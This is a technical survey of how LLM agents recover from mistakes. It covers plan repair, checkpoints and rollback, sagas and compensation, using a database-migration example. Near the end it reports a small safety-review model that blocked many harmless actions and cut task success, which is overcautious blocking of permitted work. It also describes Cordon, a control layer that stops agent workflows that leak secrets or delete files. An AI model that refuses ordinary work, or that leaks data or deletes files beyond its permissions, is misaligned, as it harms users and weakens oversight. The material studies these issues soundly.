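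Zhai and colleagues tested HyperAgent on AppWorld, a set of simulated email, payment and shopping apps. AppWorld checks that the requested changes happened and that no unintended ones did, so it resembles the database move more than a set of search questions does. With GPT-4o, HyperAgent completed 63.1% of the ordinary tasks and ReAct completed 48.8%. On the harder tasks, HyperAgent completed 35.7% and ReAct 30.2%.

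But the paper's tables conflict. One lists those HyperAgent scores under the plan-and-execute baseline and gives HyperAgent 67.1% on the ordinary tasks. HyperAgent leads ReAct in both tables, but its lead over plan-and-execute is either 18.5 or 4 points, depending on the table. In the ablations, completion fell when the planner had no access to the links between tools, and when the system picked tools by similarity of description instead of working backward from missing inputs.

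### Repairing only the affected part

In *Atomic Task Graph* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the graph mainly to limit the scope of repairs. Their system starts with a few large steps and replaces each with a smaller graph until every node is a single tool call. Each replacement must take the same inputs and deliver the same outputs as the step it replaces, so the surrounding graph stays the same. The system also keeps every intermediate version of the graph.

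Before acting, the model simulates the plan to look for missing steps, unsuitable tools and wrong dependencies. If something fails, the repair works as follows:

1. Find the failed tool calls.
2. Go back through the saved versions to the smallest earlier step that all of them came from.
3. Mark the failed calls, the relevant steps before them and the affected steps after them.
4. Freeze everything else.
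5. Change tools, insert steps or redraw arrows inside the marked part, keeping its outer inputs and outputs.

Suppose S1 to S4 all came from a larger step called "transfer the data". When S4 finds the damaged names, the system would rebuild the faulty part of that step and leave the draft notice alone. S6 can also stay as it is if the repaired step still delivers a complete table that the application can read. If the new column stores names in a format the application can't handle, the system must repair S6 too.

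Zhang and colleagues compared the system with five others on a household game (ALFWorld), a simulated shop and a simulated laboratory, using models with seven to eight billion parameters. With Llama-3-8B, the system scored 63.7% on ALFWorld. The best alternative, which also plans with a graph, scored 21.2%, and ReAct scored 3.3%.

The ReAct scores look low. Even with GPT-3.5, ReAct completed only 7.3% of the ALFWorld tasks here, compared with 43.3% with the same model in the ADaPT experiments. Differences in prompts or setup probably explain part of the new system's lead.

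With another model, Mistral-7B, the full system scored 32 points higher on ALFWorld than the best alternative. Removing local repair lowered its score by 7.7 points, and removing the simulation lowered it by 4.9. Even if the two effects are additive, they account for less than half of the lead. The rest presumably comes from other parts of the design, such as showing the model only the context relevant to each step.

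The system also took 18.4 steps per ALFWorld task, compared with 31.4 for ReAct, but Zhang and colleagues count parallel branches as one step, so the number of actions fell by less than these figures suggest. They acknowledge that locating a fault is hard when observations are noisy or the cause lies far back in the graph. The 400 damaged names are an example of the second difficulty, because the oversight happened in S1 and no step failed until S4.

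### Repair or a new plan?

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing an existing plan is, in the worst case, no easier than making a new one. Planning from scratch is the same as repairing an empty plan, so a method that can repair any plan can also plan from scratch. General classical planning and plan repair are both PSPACE-complete, which puts them in a class of problems with no known efficient method.

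Repairing a plan can be harder than planning from scratch if the repair has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because the agent must find the largest reusable part as well as a plan that works. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a computer can solve quickly, but for which deciding whether a repair can keep a given number of old steps is NP-complete, and so almost certainly slow in the worst case. This holds even when the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact.

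These results concern worst cases, and repair may well be faster on ordinary tasks. They also cover only the effort of finding a plan, not of carrying it out. Nebel and Koehler recommend keeping as many steps as possible only when keeping them matters in itself. That is often true for an agent that has already acted. A new plan for the database move might send the notice again, because the notice is part of the task and the planner may not know that it went out.

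With language models, how rewriting a whole plan compares with revising only part of it depends on the kind of mistake. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 1,150 faulty plans by introducing known errors into 200 correct ones. A model then received feedback describing the fix. Depending on the condition, it rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only the affected part with or without seeing the rest, or wrote a list of edits. For the subset of arithmetic problems, the researchers also ran the revised plans to check their answers.

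| Method | All faults | Missing step | Wrong step description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the whole plan | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Rewrite the affected part, seeing the whole plan | 65.7% | 37.8% | 88.0% |
| Rewrite the affected part alone | 54.5% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Write a list of edits | 55.3% | 26.8% | 90.7% |

The last three rows slightly overstate how well local repair works because they leave out revisions that the system couldn't fit back into the plan. This matters most for the list of edits, which failed to fit in 53 of 250 cases. Local methods did well when one description was wrong and badly when the plan lacked a step, as in a database move without S4.

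Local repair left all steps outside the affected part unchanged, while rewriting the whole plan left between 97.3% and 100% of them unchanged, depending on the fault. He et al. revised these plans before running them, so an unnecessary change did little harm. If the agent had already carried out half the plan, rewriting a finished step could have meant repeating a payment or an email.

A sensible compromise is to let the model see the whole plan and rewrite any steps it hasn't taken yet, while the harness keeps a fixed list of completed actions and their effects. Fikes and colleagues observed that a robot typically needs only a few extra actions to reach a point where the old plan works again. An agent can try to recover the same way, but a new plan based on the same false belief about the names will create the same faulty column.

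### Errors in the graph

The tests of these four systems don't measure how often a graph omits a dependency that matters. LLMCompiler's and GAP's tests mostly involved searches and calculations, which don't interfere with one another.

A missing arrow produces no error message. If the plan lacks the arrow from S4 to S6, the harness can switch the application over while the comparison is still running, and both steps may report success. If the draft notice in S5 quotes the number of customers from S1 but the plan has no arrow between them, the agent will wrongly keep the notice when S1 proves false. An unnecessary arrow usually only slows the work down, so it makes sense to run steps in sequence unless there is good reason to think they are independent, at least when they change something.

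Results can also go stale. Suppose S4 finds at ten o'clock that the tables match, a customer changes address at eleven and S6 runs at noon. The arrow from S4 to S6 doesn't help, because it only requires S4 to finish first. The harness can store the table's version number with S4's result and compare it with the current version just before S6 runs. If they differ, S4 has to run again.

Steps that share files can affect each other in ways the plan doesn't show. S3 might export the customer rows to customers.csv while S5 saves a list of recipients under the same name. The copy would then load the wrong file, even though the graph correctly shows that neither step needs the other's output. Giving each branch its own folder prevents this collision, but not collisions in a database or outside service that both branches use.

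Arthur Bernstein gave a general test for parallel programs in 1966. For each step i, let R(i) be the set of things it reads and W(i) the set of things it changes. Steps i and j can safely run at the same time if W(i) shares nothing with R(j) or W(j), and W(j) shares nothing with R(i). S3 and S5 pass if they use separate files. S7 and S8 fail if the mailing program reads addresses from the old table, because the deletion could remove the list halfway through the mailing. Agents have difficulty knowing everything a step reads and changes, because a one-line command can run a script that touches dozens of files.

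Running steps early also removes the chance to stop them. LLMCompiler's policy of starting each task as soon as it is ready works well for searches. In the database move, that policy would delete the old table while the first notices were still going out, saving one minute based on the durations above.

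## How does an agent return to an earlier state, and does it help?

Once S4 has revealed 400 damaged names, the dependency graph shows that S2 and S3 must run again, but the faulty table is still in the new database. To remove it, the harness needs a checkpoint that covers everything the agent changed. There is little research on this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on the state that agents keep between sessions and found more attention to storing that state than to recovering it. The survey describes rollback in one heading as "the rarest capability".

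Restoring a checkpoint also undoes every later change to the data it covers, including changes from steps that are independent of the undone step in the dependency graph. For example, if the agent drafts the notice (S5) while the rows are copying and then restores its whole workspace to its state before S2, it loses the draft, even though S5 doesn't depend on the table. To keep the draft, the harness needs separate snapshots of the database and of the folder that holds the draft.

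### What a checkpoint can hold

| Part of the state | Usual way to save it | What restoring it alone misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Keep the list of messages | Every change the agent made outside its context |
| Files | Git commit or file-system snapshot | Running programs that still hold the newer data in memory |
| Running programs | Copy of their memory | The files those programs expect to find |
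| Browser | Address of each page visited | Anything the website stored, such as items in a basket |
| Database | Snapshot made by the database | Scripts and settings that the agent changed elsewhere |

The context is the easiest part to restore, because the harness only has to remove the later messages. In *Git Context Controller*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the agent manage its own notes with commands modelled on Git, the program developers use to save and compare versions of their code. The agent can commit a milestone, branch to explore an idea, and merge the result.

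*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) applies the same commands to a whole workflow. It is built on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and each checkpoint stores the conversation, tool calls, environment variables and intermediate reasoning. Checkpoints save work when someone wants to compare alternatives. If a workflow has n steps and step i has xᵢ options, trying every combination from the beginning takes n · x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ steps. An agent that can return to any checkpoint needs only x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…xₙ.

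The AgentGit test had one search for paper abstracts followed by three writing steps, each with two possible prompts. Running all eight combinations from the beginning takes 32 steps, while branching from checkpoints takes 15. AgentGit finished faster than the three other frameworks but used about as many tokens as plain LangGraph, which can already return to an earlier state. The agents had no errors to recover from, so the test shows that checkpoints avoid repeated work but doesn't show whether they help a failing run recover.

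### Saving files

Restoring the context doesn't bring back a deleted file. Many coding agents therefore save files as well, but often only the ones they edit directly. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that Claude Code's per-file snapshots miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package. Their file system, BranchFS, records every change inside a folder by a method called copy-on-write:

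1. It makes the original folder read-only and gives each branch its own empty layer.
2. When a branch first changes a file, BranchFS copies that file into the branch's layer. When a branch deletes a file, BranchFS records a marker so that the original doesn't reappear.
3. The first branch to succeed commits its layer to the original folder, which makes the other branches invalid.
4. A branch that fails is discarded along with its layer.

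In the database move, the agent could write three versions of the copying script in three branches, test each on a few accented names, and commit the first that works.

BranchFS created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, because it copies no files when it creates a branch. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. Reading was slower than on an ordinary file system (1,655 megabytes per second against 8,800), although a shortcut for unchanged files raised the speed to 7,236. These delays are small compared with a model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. Wang and Zheng also propose a new operating-system command that would isolate each branch's running programs, but they have built only the file system.

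BranchFS can't branch a table on a database server, because the table isn't a file in the agent's folder. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds similar operations to the database itself, so an agent can snapshot, branch, compare and merge tables through extensions to SQL, the usual database query language. With a system like this, the harness could take a snapshot before S2 and return to it after S4 without changing the draft notice.

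### Saving running programs

A running program holds part of its state in memory. An agent may have spent ten minutes loading a large table into a Python session, and restoring the files won't bring that session back. CRIU, the standard Linux tool for saving running programs, writes a program's memory and open files to disk and can later rebuild the program from them. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that runs the agent's commands in a container, saving the programs with CRIU and the files with ZFS file system snapshots.

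*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why the harness has to restore the files and the running program together. If it restores only the files, the running program still has contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and if it restores only the program, the program resumes among files that have changed since. DeltaBox saves both while the agent waits for the model's next response, when no command is half-finished. It freezes the current layer of file changes and adds an empty layer on top. It also makes a frozen copy of the agent's program, which shares memory with the live one until either changes something. To go back, it switches to the old layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy. The agent receives its next command only after both operations finish.

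DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's state quickly because little changes between steps. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the files' contents and 12.2% of the program's memory. They compared DeltaBox with other methods on tree searches for fixes to real software bugs, in which the agent saved its state about 26 times per run and returned to an earlier one about 28 times.

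| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the files once, then repeat earlier actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Copy the files and save programs with CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Saving and restoring took 41.5% of total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. An agent that goes back only once or twice per task would gain much less from the faster restore, though it would still benefit from fast saving. DeltaBox doesn't cover files outside the task's folder, and like BranchFS, it can't undo anything the agent did to an outside service.

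### How often to save

Engineers faced this question long before there were agents, because computers crash during long calculations. Suppose saving takes C seconds, a failure occurs every M seconds on average, and the harness saves every T seconds. Saving then takes up a fraction C/T of the time. An average failure comes halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 seconds of work, so repeating lost work takes up another T/(2M). The total,

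C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM).

John Young published this rule in 1974. If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come every 3,000 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 10 × 3,000), or about 245 seconds. At that interval, saving and repeating lost work each take about 4% of the running time. With the same failure rate, E2B's save time of about one second gives an interval of about 80 seconds. DeltaBox's shorter save time gives about 8 seconds, which for many agents means saving after every action.

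Young's rule assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. A crash is obvious, but an agent can work for an hour after a mistake without any sign of it. If the mistake goes unnoticed for D seconds on average, the lost work grows from T/2 to roughly T/2 + D. In the example above, a ten-minute delay adds 600/3,000, or 20 percentage points, to the 8%. Changing the interval between saves can't reduce that extra loss, so noticing mistakes sooner would help more than saving more often.

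Every checkpoint saved during the delay also contains the mistake. With the durations from the previous section, the agent creates the faulty column about 3 minutes into the database move and finishes the comparison at 93 minutes. A harness that saves every four minutes makes about 22 checkpoints in between. If it keeps only the latest ten, it can't recover the table.

After a crash such as a power cut, rerunning the same calculation usually works, but an agent that returns to the same state with the same context may well repeat its mistake. So it has to choose which checkpoint to return to and bring back something that changes its next decision.

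### Choosing when and where to go back

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which a second model, called the assistant, reviews each action and its result and identifies the earliest wrong action. The harness then resets the environment, repeats the actions before that point, and gives the agent the assistant's explanation. To avoid needless rollbacks, the harness ignores feedback in which the assistant's average confidence per token is below 0.93. In household tasks, it also lets the agent explore for six steps before the reviews begin.

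With Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, GA-Rollback raised the success rate in a simulated shop to 41.2%, from 34.0% without rollback or written reasoning. In the household game ALFWorld, it only matched ReAct, at 89.6%. Li and colleagues say that choosing the right step to return to remains hard in such long tasks. Resetting and repeating actions also requires an environment where repetition does no harm. In the database move, repeating actions could send the customer notice twice.

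Web agents usually can't reset the site they are using. WebRollback, the system presented in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), records the address of each page the agent visits. After every action, the model decides whether to continue or go back to one of those pages. WebRollback raised full task success by about 2 to 6 percentage points with two 70-billion-parameter-class models on two sets of tasks on live websites. Results varied by up to about 4 points between runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Reopening a page doesn't reverse changes such as a placed order, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

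Later tests cast doubt on GA-Rollback's benefit for stronger models. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared its average success rate with those of ReAct and their own system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), across three benchmarks covering household tasks, simulated laboratory experiments and questions that require tools.

| Model | ReAct, no rollback | GA-Rollback | RIR |
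| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per laboratory task and RIR about once. A capable agent is often on the right track, so an unnecessary rollback is more likely to throw away good work. These results come from the developers of a rival system, but the 15-point drop with DeepSeek-V3 is large.

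RIR separates the decision to go back from the choice of checkpoint. The agent can request a review, and the system also schedules reviews, with the number of steps until the next one depending on how worrying the last one was. If the reviewer decides to go back, a model narrows the search to the part of the run that probably contains the cause. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that part where the obstacle is absent, to keep as much finished work as possible. For the damaged names, that would be the checkpoint just before S2.

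More reviewing isn't necessarily better. On the laboratory tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full system succeeded 76.8% of the time. When Yu and colleagues kept both kinds of review but ran them on a fixed schedule, the system reviewed and went back more often, and succeeded only 69.0% of the time.

RIR also controls what the agent remembers. Its notes record the goal, facts about the environment, past milestones and the reason for the last failure, but leave out the agent's current state. After the agent returns to the point before S2, "some names contain accented letters" is still true and useful, but an agent that still believed "the new table has 50,000 rows" would be wrong and might skip S3.

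### How AgentRewind works

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to go back. Each time the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the context and the agent's working folder. The harness saves the folder with a Git repository kept elsewhere, so its snapshots don't interfere with any repository that belongs to the task.

When the agent judges that it is stuck, it proceeds as follows:

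1. It asks for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what the agent did next and which files changed.
2. It chooses one and writes a note to its earlier self, covering what went wrong, which assumptions proved false and what to try instead.
3. The harness restores the files by deleting new ones, reversing edits and bringing back deleted ones.
4. It restores the earlier context from its log and adds the new note, along with the notes from any previous rewinds.
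5. The model makes a fresh decision from there.

The harness doesn't repeat the earlier actions, as GA-Rollback does, so an email that the agent sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out again.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken for testing. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue from there made new broken files that behaved correctly but didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times. Each restart restored the original files but lost the finished repairs, and the last attempt met 8 requirements. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalogue step with a note about the setting, kept the repairs, and met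 all 10.

### What the tests found

To test AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments, each with a checklist of 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't see. Each time the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in a fixed order and describes the first one that isn't met. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails at the same one five times in a row. Runs had no limit on time, steps or tokens.

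The evaluation covered four strategies. The first continued after a rejected submission, the second restarted from scratch with a record of past failures, the third continued but had a safety model review every action before it ran, and the fourth was AgentRewind. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Strategy | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
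| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate by 25.6 percentage points over continuing, and restarting raised it by 15.8. Much of the benefit therefore comes from escaping a damaged workspace, which restarting also does. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting in success rate wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. AgentRewind's advantage over the best alternative was small on tasks where an agent that only continued had short runs, and larger where its runs were longer.

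The safety reviewer, a model with four billion parameters, cut GPT-5.4's success almost in half. It blocked any action it judged unsafe, and the harness also blocked actions when the reviewer failed or gave an unreadable reply. At least one of its objections was reasonable, as it stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that the task had said to leave alone. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless. The result shows how much useful work a weak reviewer can prevent, but it isn't a fair measure of safety review in general, because the benchmark gave credit for avoiding harm only where its requirements covered it.

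Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which the continuing agent had got stuck and made two identical copies of each. Both copies received a record of the failure and a prompt to try something different, but only one could rewind. The agent recovered in 4 cases (8%) by continuing and in 15 (30%) by rewinding, so most runs stayed stuck either way. This is the cleanest evidence that rewinding itself helps, because both copies started from the same failure.

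The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks that agents complete through a command line. AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1%, the continuing agent on 78.7% (four fewer tasks), and the restarting agent on 70.8%. MettleBench probably favours rewinding, since its tasks were chosen to involve ordinary operations that destroy information, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting a column. Every MettleBench task can be solved without going back, but an agent that misses that solution risks losing more information than it would on Terminal-Bench.

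### Why half a rollback can be worse than none

The most informative results come from removing one part of AgentRewind at a time, again with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| Version | Success | Average progress through the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Never rewinding (Continue) | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Without the note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
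| Without restoring the files | 43.9% | 63.5% |

If an agent rolls back its context without restoring the files, the context describes the workspace before the mistake, but the files still contain the mistake. In the astronomy task, the agent would treat the six broken files as intact. An agent that continues without rolling back has a history that matches its files, which probably explains why it does better.

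Without the note, the files and the context match, but the context doesn't record why the agent returned to the earlier state. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes them choose the most likely next token each time, so the same context tends to produce the same decision. The agent can therefore fail five times in the same way without learning from the earlier failures, whereas an agent that continues without rolling back still has all of its failures in its context.

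Restoring the files but not the context gained less than 4 points over never rewinding. This version resembles an ordinary coding agent that undoes its own edits with Git. The failure stays in its context, but so do other actions and observations from the abandoned attempt, some of which no longer match the restored files.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on the laboratory tasks with DeepSeek-V3. ReAct succeeded 67.9% of the time, rollback without notes 69.4%, notes without rollback 70.5%, and the full system 76.8%. In that setting, using only rollback or only notes helped little but did no harm. Both experiments suggest that a harness should restore the files and context together and carry a note forward, and that doing only one of these may not be worth the effort.

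### Where AgentRewind's results don't carry over

All four strategies on MettleBench had an accurate outside checker that identified what was wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, but it makes recovery easier than in most real work, where the agent often has to notice the problem itself. In the database move, the checker would be like a colleague who examined the new table after every attempt and reported that some names didn't match. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to recognise when a run has stalled.

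AgentRewind also restores only the workspace, and not quite all of it. It leaves files such as stored passwords unchanged, doesn't save empty folders, and doesn't restore the history of a Git repository at the top level of the workspace. It doesn't undo network requests or changes to outside services.

That limit is serious for the database move. If the agent rewound to the point before S2, AgentRewind would restore its copying script and context but leave the faulty table in the new database. The agent would then have a context from before the mistake and a database from after it, much like the version that scored 43.9%. To avoid this mismatch, the harness would have to pair each checkpoint with a database snapshot. Otherwise, the agent would have to learn from the note that the table was still there.

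## What can be undone once an action has reached the outside world?

Suppose the agent sends the customer notice (S7), and five minutes later the harness restores everything the company controls to its state before the switch (S6). The customers still have an email about a move that no longer appears in the company's records.

Engineers call this the output commit problem. A system that recovers by returning to earlier states shouldn't release any output, such as a message or a cash machine's banknotes, until it is certain never to return to a state before the release. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats agents' trouble with outside services as a case of this old problem.

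Programs usually guard against crashes by saving their state before sending a message. If the machine then fails, the program resumes from a state that matches what it sent. This helps an agent less, because an agent usually rolls back when its saved state contains a mistake. The harness therefore has to hold the message until something has checked the work behind it, or send it and be ready to offset its effects later.

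An agent needs a record of its actions that reached the outside world, stored where restoring an earlier state can't erase it. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised them.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for database work that takes a long time. An ordinary database transaction is all or nothing. It typically locks the data it uses, and if any part fails, the database erases all its changes. Locks that last for hours would stop everyone else from working. A saga instead splits the job into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which becomes permanent as soon as it finishes. Each one has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ, which is a further transaction that offsets it. If Tₖ fails, the system runs

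Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₂, …, C₁.

The job therefore ends either with every step done or with every completed step compensated, as long as the compensations themselves succeed.

The database move shows why the compensations run in reverse. S7 and S8 can run in either order, so suppose the agent switches the application over (S6), deletes the old table (S8) and then tries to send the notice (S7). The mail service rejects the notice because many of the addresses in the new table are corrupt, and the company decides to go back. The agent must first compensate for S8 by restoring the old table from a backup. It can then compensate for S6 by pointing the application back at that table and copying across the orders placed since the switch. If it compensated for S6 first, the application would look for a table that no longer exists.

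If the company has no backup, neither S8 nor S6 can be compensated. One irreversible step can block the recovery of steps that were reversible when the agent took them.

Sometimes an agent should retry a failed step instead of rolling back. If the deletion in S8 fails because the connection drops, the notice is still true and the application still works, so the agent should try the deletion again.

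### Why irreversible steps go last

Suppose a task has ten steps that can run in any order, and one of them is irreversible. Each of the other nine succeeds with probability p, and a failure forces the whole task back. For simplicity, the irreversible step never fails. If it runs after k of the other steps, its effect is left behind when those k steps succeed and a later one fails. The probability of this is

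pᵏ(1 − p⁹⁻ᵏ) = pᵏ − p⁹.

The later an agent runs an irreversible step, the less likely it is that the plan will fail after that step has taken effect. In a ten-step plan where each step independently has a 98% chance of succeeding, the probability of such a failure is about 17% if the irreversible step runs first, 9% if it runs fifth, and zero if it runs last. Moving the step later doesn't affect the other steps if none of them needs its result.

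S7 and S8 can't both go last, and S7 should go before S8 because of the recovery dependency between S6 and S8. The company could also delay S7 for an hour after the switch, while the first orders come in.

Sometimes a later step needs the result of an irreversible one. For example, an agent may have to pay a non-refundable deposit to get the reference number for the rest of a booking. The agent can't leave that payment until last, so the check has to come before the payment.

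### Where compensation is only approximate

A compensating action rarely restores everything exactly as it was. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into five levels of reversibility, which apply to the database move as follows.

| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact inverse | Dropping the new table while it is still empty |
| Exact inverse under a condition | Switching back after S6, if no customer has placed an order |
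| Compensation with some loss | Switching back later and moving the new orders by hand |
| Permanent loss of something | Deleting the old table without a backup |
| Effect outside the system | Sending the notice |

Kang and colleagues score each action's reversibility from 0 to 1 and give a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible action brings the sequence's score to zero. People write the classifications by hand for each set of tools. Kang and colleagues caution that a sequence of inverse actions found this way is a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it will work.

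A compensating action can't always undo all the effects of the original action, partly because other people may act before it runs, for example by placing orders in a new database. Refunding a double charge doesn't cover an overdraft fee that the customer paid in the meantime. The compensating action can also fail. An airline may refuse a cancellation, leaving a person to sort out a half-reversed task.

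### Compensation systems for agents

In a conventional business system, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so somebody has to work out the compensations for a sequence that wasn't known in advance.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives much of this work to language models. In its travel example, a model drafts an itinerary, and after the user approves it, the system turns it into a saga of five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. The system records the bookings, the operations that produced them, and the conditions that link them, so a failed flight booking can trigger the cancellation of a hotel that depends on it.

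The tests of SagaLLM covered four planning problems and did not undo any live bookings. In one, a group of friends had to reach a wedding, and an accident at one o'clock tripled all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at one o'clock, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but left the driving times unchanged. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions that later planning can't alter, which guards against DeepSeek R1's error. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone there on time. They compare individual schedules and give no success rates, so the tests support keeping an unalterable log more than they support automatic compensation.

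STRATUS, a system for agents that repair faults in cloud services, adds a rule for deciding when to undo actions. Kang and colleagues describe how it divides a repair into short transactions, each with a checkpoint. An undo agent keeps the actions taken on a stack and reverses them, starting with the latest. The system uses a single number for the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or undo each transaction, so that a repair doesn't leave the service worse off.

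The rule depends heavily on that number. If the number counted failed customer requests, deleting the old table in S8 wouldn't change it, and the deletion would pass. The undo stack also needs an inverse for every action on it. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for such rollback rules comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, relies less on the model's judgement. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an add-on that records every tool call in a log, along with its inputs and result. When a call fails, RAC proceeds as follows:

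1. If the fault looks temporary, it retries the call after a pause.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it uses the log to work out which completed actions depended on which, and compensates for all of them, starting with the latest.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

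RAC looks up which action reverses another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", in the developer's settings or the tool's published description. If neither gives an answer, it queries a model. If it still finds no compensating action, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite. The assumption is badly wrong for S7. Nothing reverses "send email", so RAC would treat the notice as if it had changed nothing.

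The most relevant tests involve failures that the task description doesn't mention. Each system attempted each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Model | ReAct | ReAct told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail temporarily | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
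| Machines fail permanently | Gemini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | Gemini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the flight problem requires the agent to reverse several completed actions, and RAC solved it in two of six attempts. It did better on the machine problems, where an agent can succeed by retrying or by giving up cleanly. Three runs per cell are too few for firm conclusions, and the paper gives two different results for RAC on another problem with the same model (3 of 3 and 1 of 3). The SagaLLM results are also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues had to modify the published code to make it run.

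In one SagaLLM run with no limits on tokens or attempts, the system replanned ten times in response to a permanent machine failure, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, and used five million tokens before it stopped. In a simulation this wastes only computing time, but a real booking service would charge for the cancellations.

RAC also compensates for everything the agent has done, even steps that the failure didn't affect. In the database move, if S6 failed, RAC would remove the new table and its rows, although S4 had just shown that they were correct. RAC could use the dependency graph to undo only the affected steps, but Perera and colleagues leave partial compensation to future work.

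### How Cordon holds effects back

Compensation starts only after an action has done damage. The alternative is to delay the action's effects until the agent has finished the related work and all of it has been checked together. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for a whole task.

Their example is an agent that investigates a service outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon handles the task in four stages:

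1. It intercepts each tool call and assigns it to the current task. It also records which results came from which, so the summary stays linked to the log with the key even if the model has reworded everything.
2. It applies file changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a file, but the real files stay as they were.
3. It puts the chat message in an outbox, with its destination and its links to earlier results.
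4. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the file changes to the real workspace and sending the message. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the message.

Some actions need a person's approval before the commit, and the outbox holds them until the answer arrives.

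Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each broke a policy, for example by leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file, or deleting an unusually large number of files with a routine cleanup command. An agent without protection completed the violation in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and methods stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 only afterwards, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

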